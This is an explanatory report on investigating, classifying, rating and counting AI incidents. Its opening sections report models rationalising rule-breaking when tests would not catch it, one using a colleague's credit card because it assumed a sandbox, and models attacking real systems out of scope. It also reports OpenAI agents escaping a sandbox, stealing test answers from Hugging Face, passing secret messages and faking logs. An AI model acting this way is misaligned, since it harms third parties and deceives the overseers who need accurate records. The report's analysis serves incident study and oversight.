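One search used AI models to classify training episodes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. In roughly 2 to 4% of episodes, the model recognised a rule or other constraint and then gave a reason not to follow it. The most common reason, in 42% of the flagged episodes, was that the tests would not check for violations. The model claimed that the situation wasn't real in only 0.5% of them.

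For Mythos 5, the overall rate fell from 3.4% early in training to 2.0% near the end. Anthropic took this and similar results for other models as a sign that training did not directly encourage the behaviour. That is reasonable, but the average could fall even if training still rewarded the behaviour on a few kinds of task. Also, the classifier could detect biased reasoning only when the model wrote it down.

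Anthropic also ran a narrower search for reckless or dishonest acts that the model excused by saying that a website was simulated. These appeared in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes and were concentrated in computer-use tasks where a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable. In one, the model used a colleague's credit card on the grounds that it was working in a sandbox.

The model was right about the sandbox. Many training environments are simulated, and Anthropic suspects that its models may have learned to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. If so, they could have learned an assumption that was nearly always correct but dangerous on the real internet.

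The most specific finding concerned staff's choice between two versions of Mythos 5. Anthropic trained the first on a few early tasks designed to teach appropriate boundaries, such as accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle made a task impossible. It left these tasks out of the second version's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Anthropic released the second version, which employees found much more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs.

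Anthropic now considers removing those tasks a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment. In a later experiment, it took a copy of the model from midway through training and gave it a wider range of alignment tasks. The copy's average bias score fell from 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased. The released Mythos 5 had started from the same point and ended at 4.1.

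The experiment shows that more alignment training would have helped, but not how much the original decision contributed to the incident, because it used a broader set of tasks than the one staff had removed. The second version of Mythos 5 also differed in that its training penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, which could conceivably make a model less likely to ask whether a system is in scope.

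The biased-reasoning score also does not explain why Mythos 5's incident was the most serious, because Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 both had slightly worse averages on the same test. But the decision about the two versions is the kind of organisational cause that an investigator would miss by studying only the model's behaviour, and outsiders could not have learned of it unless Anthropic told them.

### How far to trust the findings

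Some observers emphasize the misconfiguration more. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, because the same outside partner had built all four tests. Anthropic agrees that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated.

But Mythos 5 behaved similarly in a test without that misconfiguration. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model acted outside the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The misconfiguration therefore explains how the models in Anthropic's tests reached the internet, but not why they behaved as they did once there.

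A developer that investigates itself also has reasons to judge its product leniently. To Anthropic's credit, its second diagnosis was harsher than its first, and it published Mythos 5's transcript for others to examine. The conclusions that suit Anthropic deserve more caution, such as that the incidents did not reveal a new kind of misalignment and that current training methods can probably fix these problems. Anthropic also chose which experiments to run. METR has begun an independent investigation with access to staff and transcripts.

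AISI's own study provides a partial check. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted Mythos 5 from a summary of the AISI incident and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. After about four pieces, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. A section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

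As in Anthropic's experiments, extra information changed what the model said much more than what it did. But in Anthropic's version, the model had always dropped its original plan after reading a plain statement of reality. Anthropic put that statement in the latest tool output, while AISI put its information in a long summary, so the difference may again be due to how recently the model had read it.

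Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave about whether the maintainer was real. One was that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers keep such files. All 15 favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning". They could test it further by giving a model a task it can finish only if it concludes that something is real, and checking whether its errors then favour that conclusion.

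They suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion helps them complete a task, but acknowledge that their evidence is indirect because they lacked details of the training. Anthropic had those details and found that biased reasoning did not increase during training, which is some evidence against the idea.

The AISI study was not fully independent. The researchers shared findings with Anthropic as they worked, and they were investigating an incident in their own institute's tests. They also used Claude Opus 5 to simulate the tools and classify the results.

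Anthropic also relied heavily on AI graders, and staff could not check all of the graders' output by hand. It has the most confidence in comparisons between conditions, because a grader that is too strict or lenient will usually be so in both. One such comparison is the rise from 11% to 88% after investigators added signs of reality. The contrast between 79% and 1% is less reliable, because one figure comes from answers to a question and the other from a classification of free-form reasoning. Comparisons between conditions can still mislead if the edits affect the grader as well as the model, for example by making the same action look more harmful.

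Investigators can't safely repeat the incidents on the real internet, and this is the hardest limitation to remove. In the longer re-runs, a model that called its surroundings simulated was correct, which makes its willingness to continue harder to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating harmful behaviour in such tests as important evidence of misalignment. They note that OpenAI found signs that its models thought they were in a simulation in 0.76% of real internal use. A model that behaves well only when it believes its surroundings are real will sometimes mistake real use for a simulation.

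## Classifying an incident and rating its severity

An investigation like Anthropic's can fill dozens of pages. Someone has to reduce those pages to a few labels to find similar incidents or work out whether this one must be reported to a regulator. Separate labels record why the incident happened, what harm it did, and which legal duties it triggers.

The answers vary independently. An agent with too much access might delete a company's files or publish a patient's records. A developer that sorted incidents only by harm would file these two separately and might never notice that they had the same cause. If it sorted them only by cause, its categories wouldn't show that one was much worse for the people involved. Neither label would determine whether the law requires a report.

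### Labels for causes

The AI Incident Database hosts a taxonomy called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF). Labellers record what the system was for, such as recognising faces, and what technology it used, such as a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models). They also record the technical failure that led to the harm, such as training data that did not represent everyone the system would be used on.

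Public reports often leave the cause uncertain, so labellers mark each entry as "known" or "potential" and save their reasoning and the passage they relied on. Other editors can then upgrade or downgrade the label, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). For example, when Grok began bringing up South Africa, an outside labeller could have entered an edited system prompt as a potential cause on the first day and changed it to known once xAI confirmed it.

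GMF covers only technical failures. A deepfake tool that works as its maker intended has no failure to record, and there is no natural place to record a manager's decision to approve a risky launch. Categories based on technology also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues note that a taxonomy designed before transformers would now put most incidents under "other". Adding a transformer category helps only until nearly every product uses transformers, after which the label no longer distinguishes between incidents.

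The MIT AI Risk Repository has a simpler causal taxonomy with three parts: entity (whether a human or an AI system caused the event), intent (whether the outcome was intended) and timing (before or after deployment). Labellers need little technical knowledge to apply it, but it is very coarse. Of the 72 harmful agent incidents that Wang and colleagues analysed, 62 had no attacker. Most of those would probably get the same three labels, whether the agent had deleted the wrong database or emailed the wrong customer.

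### Labels for harm

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, developed a framework that separates tangible from intangible harm. Tangible harm requires an observable injury, loss or damage. Intangible harm, such as a violation of someone's rights, usually can't be observed directly and often depends on social norms. Labellers also record whether the harm has happened or is only possible.

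That last question can be very hard to answer for intangible harm. Paeth and colleagues give the example of YouTube's recommendation system, which allegedly showed more content about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It isn't clear that any one viewer was harmed, though the effect on society could be serious.

The second taxonomy in MIT's repository sorts cases into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The domains include misinformation, privacy and security, and "AI system safety, failures and limitations". Sidhu and colleagues count this as a taxonomy of harms, but the last of those domains describes the source of a problem rather than the harm it caused. MIT built the list for foreseeable risks, so it fits records of past incidents imperfectly.

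The OECD's reporting framework combines questions about cause and harm in one form. According to *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, an article on the OECD's website, the framework's designers started with 88 possible criteria and cut them to 29, grouped under eight dimensions. Seven of the 29 are mandatory, including a description of the incident, the type of harm, its severity, and the connection between the AI system and the incident.

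Sidhu and colleagues report that the form also distinguishes a direct cause from a contributing factor, and has categories for human error, intentional misuse and overreliance on the system. Reporters can also say whether the failure was in the data, the model or the wider system, how autonomous the system was, and whether the people affected included groups such as children. A developer could fill in most of this. Someone who lost money after following a chatbot's advice could describe what happened, but would have no way of knowing whether the data, the model or the wider system had failed.

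CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* calls for one standardised and authoritative classification system, and warns that "inconsistent data creates meaningless data". Its review of other sectors found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had left gaps and produced records that nobody could compare. This position can be reconciled with the view of Sidhu and colleagues that several taxonomies can usefully coexist, if everyone records the same basic facts, such as the model version, the agent's permissions and the losses. Researchers can then apply whichever labels suit their question, and relabel old incidents when the categories change.

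### One break-in under several schemes

The OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face shows how much each scheme leaves out. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes what was public in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had turned off the safety classifiers that normally block such activity. The models were in a sandbox without internet access, but they got out through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions. KQED reported that month that it was still unclear whether the models had taken customer data.

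The labels below are an illustration, not official entries.

| Scheme | Likely labels | What the labels leave out |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | Goal: exploiting software flaws. Method: language-model agents. Failure: a flaw in the sandbox (known); training that favoured results over limits (potential) | The harm, and OpenAI's decision to turn off the classifiers |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Entity: AI. Intent: unclear, because the agents broke in to reach a goal but OpenAI did not want them to. Timing: before deployment | How the agents got out |
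| CSET | Tangible: costs to Hugging Face (occurred). Intangible: loss of privacy (unclear) | The cause, and what the same agents might do elsewhere |
| MIT domains | AI system safety, failures and limitations | Who was harmed, and how badly |

Anthropic's four incidents could easily get the same MIT causal labels as this OpenAI incident, even though OpenAI's agents found a way through a barrier and Anthropic had left the connection open by mistake. Checking the network settings could have prevented Anthropic's incidents but might not have prevented OpenAI's.

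Incident reports sometimes lack the detail needed to classify an incident precisely. Paeth and colleagues give the example of accidents involving the same model of self-driving car. One car may have braked unexpectedly on a highway, and another may have misidentified a stop sign. These faults would need different fixes, but the reports often contain no technical details to distinguish them, so investigations group the accidents together. A more detailed taxonomy would not help, because the labeller would have no information for choosing among the extra labels.

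### Do labellers agree?

If two people label the same incidents differently, an apparent trend may only reflect who did the labelling. Counting how often they agree can be a misleading check when a label is rare. If two people each mark 2% of incidents as "critical" at random, they will still agree about 96% of the time, because both will usually leave the label off.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

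κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

P<sub>o</sub> is the observed rate of agreement and P<sub>e</sub> is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used a language model to label how organisations had responded to thousands of incidents. Two people then labelled 300 of the records without seeing the model's answers. One of the 32 labels was "access management", which covers rules about who may use a system and for what. The model and the second person applied it as follows:

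| | Person: yes | Person: no |
|---|---|---|
| Model: yes | 43 | 2 |
| Model: no | 9 | 246 |

They agreed on 43 + 246 = 289 of the 300 records, so P<sub>o</sub> is 0.963. The model applied the label to 45 records (15%) and the person to 52 (17.3%). If they had done so independently, they would both have said yes, or both no, at this rate:

P<sub>e</sub> = (0.15 × 0.173) + (0.85 × 0.827) = 0.729

Kappa is therefore (0.963 − 0.729) / (1 − 0.729), or 0.865 without rounding the intermediate figures. Agreement between the model and the person was about 86% of the way from chance to perfect.

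The two people had a kappa of only 0.703 on this label. On "conflict of interest protections", their kappa was 0.17 even though they agreed on 97% of records. Both people applied that label to just one record, and nine others received it from only one person.

Across all 32 labels, the model agreed with each person (kappa 0.84 and 0.88) at least as closely as the two people agreed with each other (0.76). All three could still agree on a wrong label, because they worked from a list of actions that a model had extracted from a news article, and that list could be wrong. In a separate check, another model judged 86.7% of the extracted statements to be faithful to the article.

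These figures are for responses and may not apply to causes or severity. Labellers can usually learn from a news article that a company withdrew a feature, but often not why the model failed. Paeth and colleagues do not give a kappa, but they report that CSET's team reduced disagreement about harm by repeatedly revising its definitions and examples. Some disagreement remained, partly because labellers had different cultural and personal experiences.

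Weighted kappa suits severity ratings better than ordinary kappa because it gives partial credit for near agreement on ordered levels. Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between "minor" and "moderate" as just as bad as one between "minor" and "catastrophic". Anyone who publishes statistics on causes or severity should have two people label a sample independently and report their agreement for each label, since a good average can hide a label that nobody applies consistently.

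### Legal categories and deadlines

Legal classification leaves less room for error, because a company that misclassifies an incident may break the law, and it may have only days to decide. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its results. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all define "critical safety incident" the same way and apply to developers of the most advanced models.

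| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Rules for high-risk systems postponed |
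| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Starts January 1, 2028 |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The start date for New York's law comes from METR (2026), and the date for Illinois's comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The reporting deadlines also run from different points. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, according to the Counsel Stack copy of the statute. New York's 72 hours start when the developer has a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, according to Future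 of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), so a developer there may have to report before it is certain.

The deadlines in the table come from Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for these systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for those built into regulated products. Most of the Act has applied since August 2026, so Article 73 may formally be in force, but it probably has little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply.

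EU obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, according to Cooley. ComplexDiscovery notes that the EU's AI Office gained its full enforcement powers a year later. For the most capable of these models, the obligations include reporting serious incidents, and the European Commission has published a separate form for this.

The Omnibus also affects where reports go. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office alone will supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and will receive serious incident reports. If a bank builds a product on another company's model, a national authority may be responsible instead. Reports about a flaw in one model could therefore go to several offices.

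#### Events before harm

The EU definition does not cover near misses. The American definition mostly doesn't either. Three of its four categories require actual harm:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
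- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit the behaviour.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone is hurt. Arnold and Llerena considered whether it covered the Hugging Face break-in. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception arguably did not apply, because this test was meant to measure skill at cyberattacks. But it was unclear in July whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. It was even harder to argue that the incident showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, because it injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

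On August 10, a California official told a hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make it much easier to argue that the incident involved deception, but a report would still require increased catastrophic risk.

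Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may have to investigate an incident before it can tell whether the law requires a report, even though reporting is meant to bring out the information that such an investigation would uncover. They would require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in areas such as cyberattacks, or expose a failure of safety or security. The state's emergency services office told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every security breach at an AI company.

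That concern is reasonable if each report takes weeks to prepare and review. It is weaker if companies only have to send a short notice, and Arnold and Llerena would keep the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the break-in, though it had opposed the bill (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

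Short deadlines mean the first report will often get the cause wrong. Anthropic took about six weeks to revise its diagnosis, far longer than any of the deadlines in the table. The European Commission's form allows for this, since the first report needs to give only the likely cause and the root cause is left for a final report. GMF's "potential" label would also help by keeping regulators from counting an early guess as a finding.

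### Rating severity

A severity scale sorts incidents into ordered levels so that people can decide which to deal with first. Here is a simple invented one:

| Level | Harm to health | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief distress | Under $1,000 |
| 2 | Injury or distress that needs treatment | $1,000 to $100,000 |
| 3 | Permanent injury or a single death | $100,000 to $100 million |
| 4 | Several deaths | Over $100 million |

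The levels only rank incidents, so level 4 doesn't mean twice as bad as level 2. An average of 1.3 could describe a month of small problems or a month with one disaster. Each row also involves a value judgement. This scale puts a death on the same level as a loss of $100,000, and many people would reasonably object. One solution is to publish the ratings for health and money separately.

Some proposals consider more than the size of the harm. CSET's later work on mandatory reporting, as summarised by Sidhu and colleagues, also considers whether the harm can be remedied, whether people had a choice about being exposed to the system, and how often the harm occurs. Sidhu and colleagues point out that reporters may not know at first how many people were harmed or whether the damage can be undone. An early rating should therefore be provisional and have a review date.

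The rating also depends on what counts as one incident. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. Recorded as a single incident, the scandal would be near the top of any severity scale, but if each family had a separate entry, many of those entries might be rated moderate.

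Investigators can rate an incident's potential severity, meaning the worst outcome that could plausibly have followed, as well as its actual harm. Actual harm alone is not enough to set priorities. The Hugging Face break-in did limited damage, but agents that can escape a sandbox and break into another company could do far more. Potential severity is more subjective, so investigators should explain what would have had to go differently for the worst outcome to happen.

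For a general-purpose model, potential severity also depends on how many products use it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a flaw makes an agent overwrite the wrong file once in every 100,000 tasks, and each mistake costs a user $50. A product that handles 10,000 tasks a day would have one such incident about every ten days, and its users would lose roughly $1,800 a year. Each incident would be level 1, and the company might reasonably give the flaw its lowest priority.

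If 2,000 similar products run on the same model, the flaw causes 200 incidents a day and losses of about $3.7 million a year, which is level 3. Some products will avoid the problem because they don't let the agent change files or because they keep backups. But even if the flaw affects only a tenth of the products, the losses come to $365,000 a year, which is still level 3. Both figures are far below SB 53's $1 billion threshold, so the developer can't rely on the legal category to decide what deserves attention.

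The total is also calculated as if every mistake cost $50. One of the 2,000 products might manage patients' medication lists, where overwriting the wrong file could injure someone. The company that first reported the problem can't know this, and its level 1 rating is correct for its own product. The developer has to rate the flaw again for all the products that use the model, which it can do only if deployers report minor incidents as well as serious ones.

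## Counting incidents and estimating trends

Once incidents have labels, people can count them and look for trends. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that there were more in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. Far more people were using AI by 2025, and journalists were paying it more attention, so the count could have grown even if the average system had become safer.

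### The reporting equation

The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

reports = exposure × harm per use × share reported

Exposure is how much people use a system. Harm per use is the fraction of uses that end in harm, and the share reported is the fraction of harmful events that reach whoever is counting.

Suppose that reports about a chatbot triple in a year while its use grows sixfold (an invented example). What happened to harm per use depends on the share reported:

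| Share reported | Harm per use | Harmful events |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled | Fell to a quarter | 1.5 times as many |
| Unchanged | Halved | 3 times as many |
| Halved | Unchanged | 6 times as many |
| Fell to a quarter | Doubled | 12 times as many |

The same reports could come from a chatbot with a quarter of the risk per use or one with twice the risk. In every row, more people get hurt, which matters to a hospital or a regulator even if each conversation carries less risk.

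The share of incidents reported varies widely between fields. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Better reporting could therefore raise the count of wildlife collisions by at most about a tenth, while the fraud count would roughly double if another 5% of victims complained. The reporting rate for most AI harms is probably closer to that for fraud.

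### Estimating harm and exposure separately

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) draws on epidemiology to propose a way to estimate trends from public data. The analyst first writes a monitoring question that defines who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count and over what period. "Are chatbots dangerous?" is too vague to answer. A question that at least defines what to look for is "Among conversations in which US users seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, in how many per year does the chatbot encourage or fail to discourage them?"

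The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, preferably from an authoritative source such as a crash register. If there isn't one, the analyst combines partial sources or asks experts for a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst abstains. The overall confidence rating is that of the weaker estimate, so a poor estimate of miles driven lowers the rating even when the crash data is excellent.

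Dividing harm by exposure gives harm per exposure, and the two trends together determine the category:

| Category | Harm per exposure | Exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising or flat | Urgent investigation, possibly regulation |
| Mitigating | Falling or flat | Rising | Keep monitoring in case safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Rising or flat | Falling | Protect the people still exposed |
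| Receding | Falling | Falling or flat | Continue what is working |
| Unclassifiable | One or both trends unclear | One or both trends unclear | Collect better data |

A simulation then varies the estimates within the analyst's margins of error and gives each category a weight. It classifies results with a nearly flat trend as Unclassifiable, and adds weight to that category when the direction of a trend is uncertain.

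Comparing two periods cancels out any bias that stays constant. If a source always misses 90% of cases, its trend is still right. But the comparison can't correct for changes in the share of cases missed, and a wave of lawsuits or news stories can change that share quickly.

#### Chatbots and self-harm

For the question about self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues compared 2024 with 2025. They estimated that weekly US users of all chatbots grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that rate to all chatbots and estimated about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

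The researchers also used OpenAI's published test results for its models to estimate that ChatGPT gave undesired responses in 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. By these estimates, the number of harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while the rate fell from 60% to about 33%. The researchers classified the trend as Mitigating, with medium confidence. In the simulation, that category had a weight of 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for Unclassifiable and 9.8% for Escalating.

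The fall in the rate comes entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models, because the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by OpenAI's failure rate. Those tests used deliberately challenging conversations, so the totals of 2.4 and 4 million are probably too high. The direction of the trend is easier to believe, at least for ChatGPT. Companion apps such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers, may have had a different trend, and an average dominated by ChatGPT would not show it.

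Annual totals also hide a drop in harm during 2025, showing only an increase from 2024. On the same assumptions, about 31,000 users a week received an undesired response in January 2024 and about 29,000 in December 2025, despite a sevenfold increase in users. The weekly number must have risen well above that level in between and then dropped once the newer models arrived.

#### Self-driving cars and cyberattacks

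The data on self-driving cars are better because US rules require companies to report certain crashes. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 reports of injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 crashes per million miles. They classified this trend, too, as Mitigating, with a weight of 91%.

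The mileage estimate for 2025 is the weak point. The researchers scaled up figures from Waymo, the largest operator, which accounted for 49% of the industry's miles in one source and 68% of crash reports in another. They averaged the two percentages to estimate its share of miles. But a company's share of crashes equals its share of miles only if it crashes as often per mile as its competitors. Using 49% alone would give about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and 68% would give about 7.5. Both are below 9.4, so the conclusion still holds if companies reported crashes the same way in both years.

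The researchers did not estimate a trend for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. Verizon's annual reports showed breaches at large firms falling from 117 to 50 while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The size of the victim was unknown for 892 of those 1,300, so the fall at large firms could easily be noise. Exposure was even harder to measure because it should include failed attacks, which firms rarely disclose and attackers never do. The researchers also could not classify the trend in deepfake investment scams. The difficulty with deliberate harms is a serious gap in the method, since they include many of the most worrying harms from AI.

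### Where the public totals come from

Most submissions to the AI Incident Database are news articles, which editors check and group into incidents. When Mengesha and colleagues studied the database, it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. A few active contributors can therefore noticeably change what the database contains.

Editors' choices about what to look for can also affect a database's incident count. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, bringing its numbering to 1618. The previous two roundups covered 109 and 108, with 109 the more recent. At least 15 of the new incidents are from Kosovo, which is more than a third of the increase over the previous roundup. Atherton had come across reports of AI-generated election videos there and went looking for earlier cases. The new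 additions also include a wrongful arrest from 2021. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* grew from about 17,629 entries in mid-September 2026 to about 18,935 on November 10. It gained roughly 23 entries a day, compared with fewer than two a day for the AI Incident Database, because it sorts news stories automatically.

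Much of that difference comes from what the monitor includes. In autumn 2026 its "hazards" included a forecast that AI would eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years, Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts, and a call by AI company leaders to slow development. The monitor also tends to count old events again. The OECD acknowledges that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry. For example, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government website in June, but the breach appeared under a November date when the prime minister announced a new regulator.

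The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Measuring the share partly corrects for growing interest in AI, but it divides incidents by news stories instead of by how much AI is used. A month full of articles about AI companies' stock prices would lower the percentage even if AI caused just as much harm. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (OECD, 2026) tracks 14 themes by their share of coverage, so a theme's share can fall while the harm increases.

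All 1,600 incidents in MIT's tracker come from the AI Incident Database, as MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains. An increase that appears in both sources should therefore count as one piece of evidence. The tracker uses a language model to label incidents by cause, harm and severity. Trends in severity need particular caution, because two experts who rated ten of the incidents for MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reached a weighted kappa of only 0.31.

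#### What the news leaves out

A harmful event reaches any of these sources only if someone notices the harm, recognises that AI was involved, keeps a record and tells a journalist, and a database then picks up the story. If half of the remaining cases were lost at each of these five steps, about 3% would reach the database. If AI's role were recognised in three quarters of the noticed cases instead of half, reports would rise by 50% with no change in the harm.

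The filters favour sudden, dramatic events with an English-speaking victim who is willing to talk. A robotaxi that hits a pedestrian will probably make the news. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises applicants from certain postcodes in a country where few journalists write in English. Each applicant sees only their own rejection, and the bank may replace the model before anyone discovers the pattern.

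News reports also rarely help trace a fault to a general-purpose model. According to Booth, the developer was unknown in more than a third of incidents since 2023. Victims of a deepfake scam can usually name the platform where they saw the video, but not the tool that made it. Most of the tens of thousands of cases that AI companies were reviewing in 2026 never appeared in the news.

### One fault or a thousand incidents?

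Even if every harm were recorded, the number of incidents would depend on what counts as one incident. The AI Incident Database has one entry for Discord's automated moderation system wrongly banning more than 8,000 users, but separate entries for individual court cases in which lawyers filed citations invented by AI. Three such cases therefore add more to the incident count than all the Discord bans together.

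Counting database entries can give a very different trend from counting cases of harm. In the self-harm study, a language model searched the database and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. When it estimated how many cases of harm those entries described, the total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries that described widespread patterns, one of them based on OpenAI's figures.

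General-purpose models make this problem worse. Suppose one fault in a model causes harm in a thousand products. Counting it as one incident gives it the same weight as a fault in a single obscure app, and the count doesn't rise as the fault spreads. Counting it as a thousand incidents suggests a thousand separate problems, when the developer might be able to fix them all with one change. The total would also depend on how companies package their products, since a company that split one app into ten would report ten incidents instead of one.

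Wei and Heim distinguish a flaw in a system from the events it leads to, and a database could record both. Each fault would have its own number, and each occurrence would have an entry with the date, product, model version and harm, linked to the fault. Here is an invented example with the same growth in use as before, assuming that every occurrence gets reported:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
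| Uses | 4 million | 24 million |
| Occurrences | 400 | 1,200 |
| Model faults behind them | 10 | 4 |
| Occurrences per million uses | 100 | 50 |

A developer could truthfully report that faults had fallen by 60%, and a critic could truthfully report that incidents had tripled. Records of both faults and incidents would show that the developer made fewer mistakes but that those mistakes reached many more people.

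Suppose also that one fault caused 1,100 of the occurrences in year 2. Without it, the rate would have been about 4 per million instead of 50, so the developer knows to fix that fault first and can then check whether those occurrences stop. The trend is also much less certain than it would be with 1,200 independent cases, because next year's total depends mostly on whether another fault spreads as widely.

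The links would often be provisional, because showing that two products failed for the same reason can take weeks of re-running a system. Until then, recording the exact model version would at least let investigators find likely matches.

### Who knows how much people use a model?

Calculating harm per use requires a measure of use, which for cars is usually miles driven. General-purpose models have no obvious equivalent, because a "use" could be a one-line question or an agent's 30-hour run with thousands of actions. If people move from short questions to long agent runs, harm per conversation may rise while harm per action falls.

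Total use is often the wrong denominator for an incident rate. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations in a year, 100,000 of them medical, and gives dangerous advice in 1% of the medical ones. The overall rate is one in a thousand. If nine million conversations about programming are added the next year, the overall rate falls to one in ten thousand, although the medical advice is just as dangerous. The analyst needs the number of medical conversations, which only someone who can classify the conversations can supply.

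Several companies each have part of the usage data. The developer can count requests to its own servers, but one customer's question may generate 20 requests, and the developer may not know what the product is for. The deployer knows its customers and their tasks, but only for its own product. Cloud companies that host the model see some of the remaining traffic. Nobody knows the total usage of an open-weight model that people run on their own computers.

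These companies have commercial reasons to keep usage figures private. OpenAI's 0.15% figure was unusually helpful, but Mengesha and colleagues found no equivalent for Google's Gemini as of May 2026. They had to assume that users of other chatbots behaved like ChatGPT users, even as ChatGPT's market share fell to around 60%.

Deployers could make incident rates much easier to estimate by stating in each incident report how many similar tasks the product handled that month. For example, a bank might report three wrong account transfers in 200,000 attempts. If the developer received such figures from every bank using the same model version, it could calculate a rate for that task without seeing any customer's conversation.

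## Testing whether the incident could happen again

A recurrence test is an evaluation that recreates a known incident and measures how often a model repeats the behaviour. Incident rates describe models that people already use, but a recurrence test also works on a new model that has no incident reports yet. For example, a developer could run one before releasing a model, or a bank could run one before switching its help desk to a new model.

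### Turning an incident into a test

A recurrence test, unlike a counterfactual replay, starts from the beginning in a new setting. Its designers keep the features of the incident that they think mattered, vary the rest (names, wording, the type of company), run several models many times and grade what the models do.

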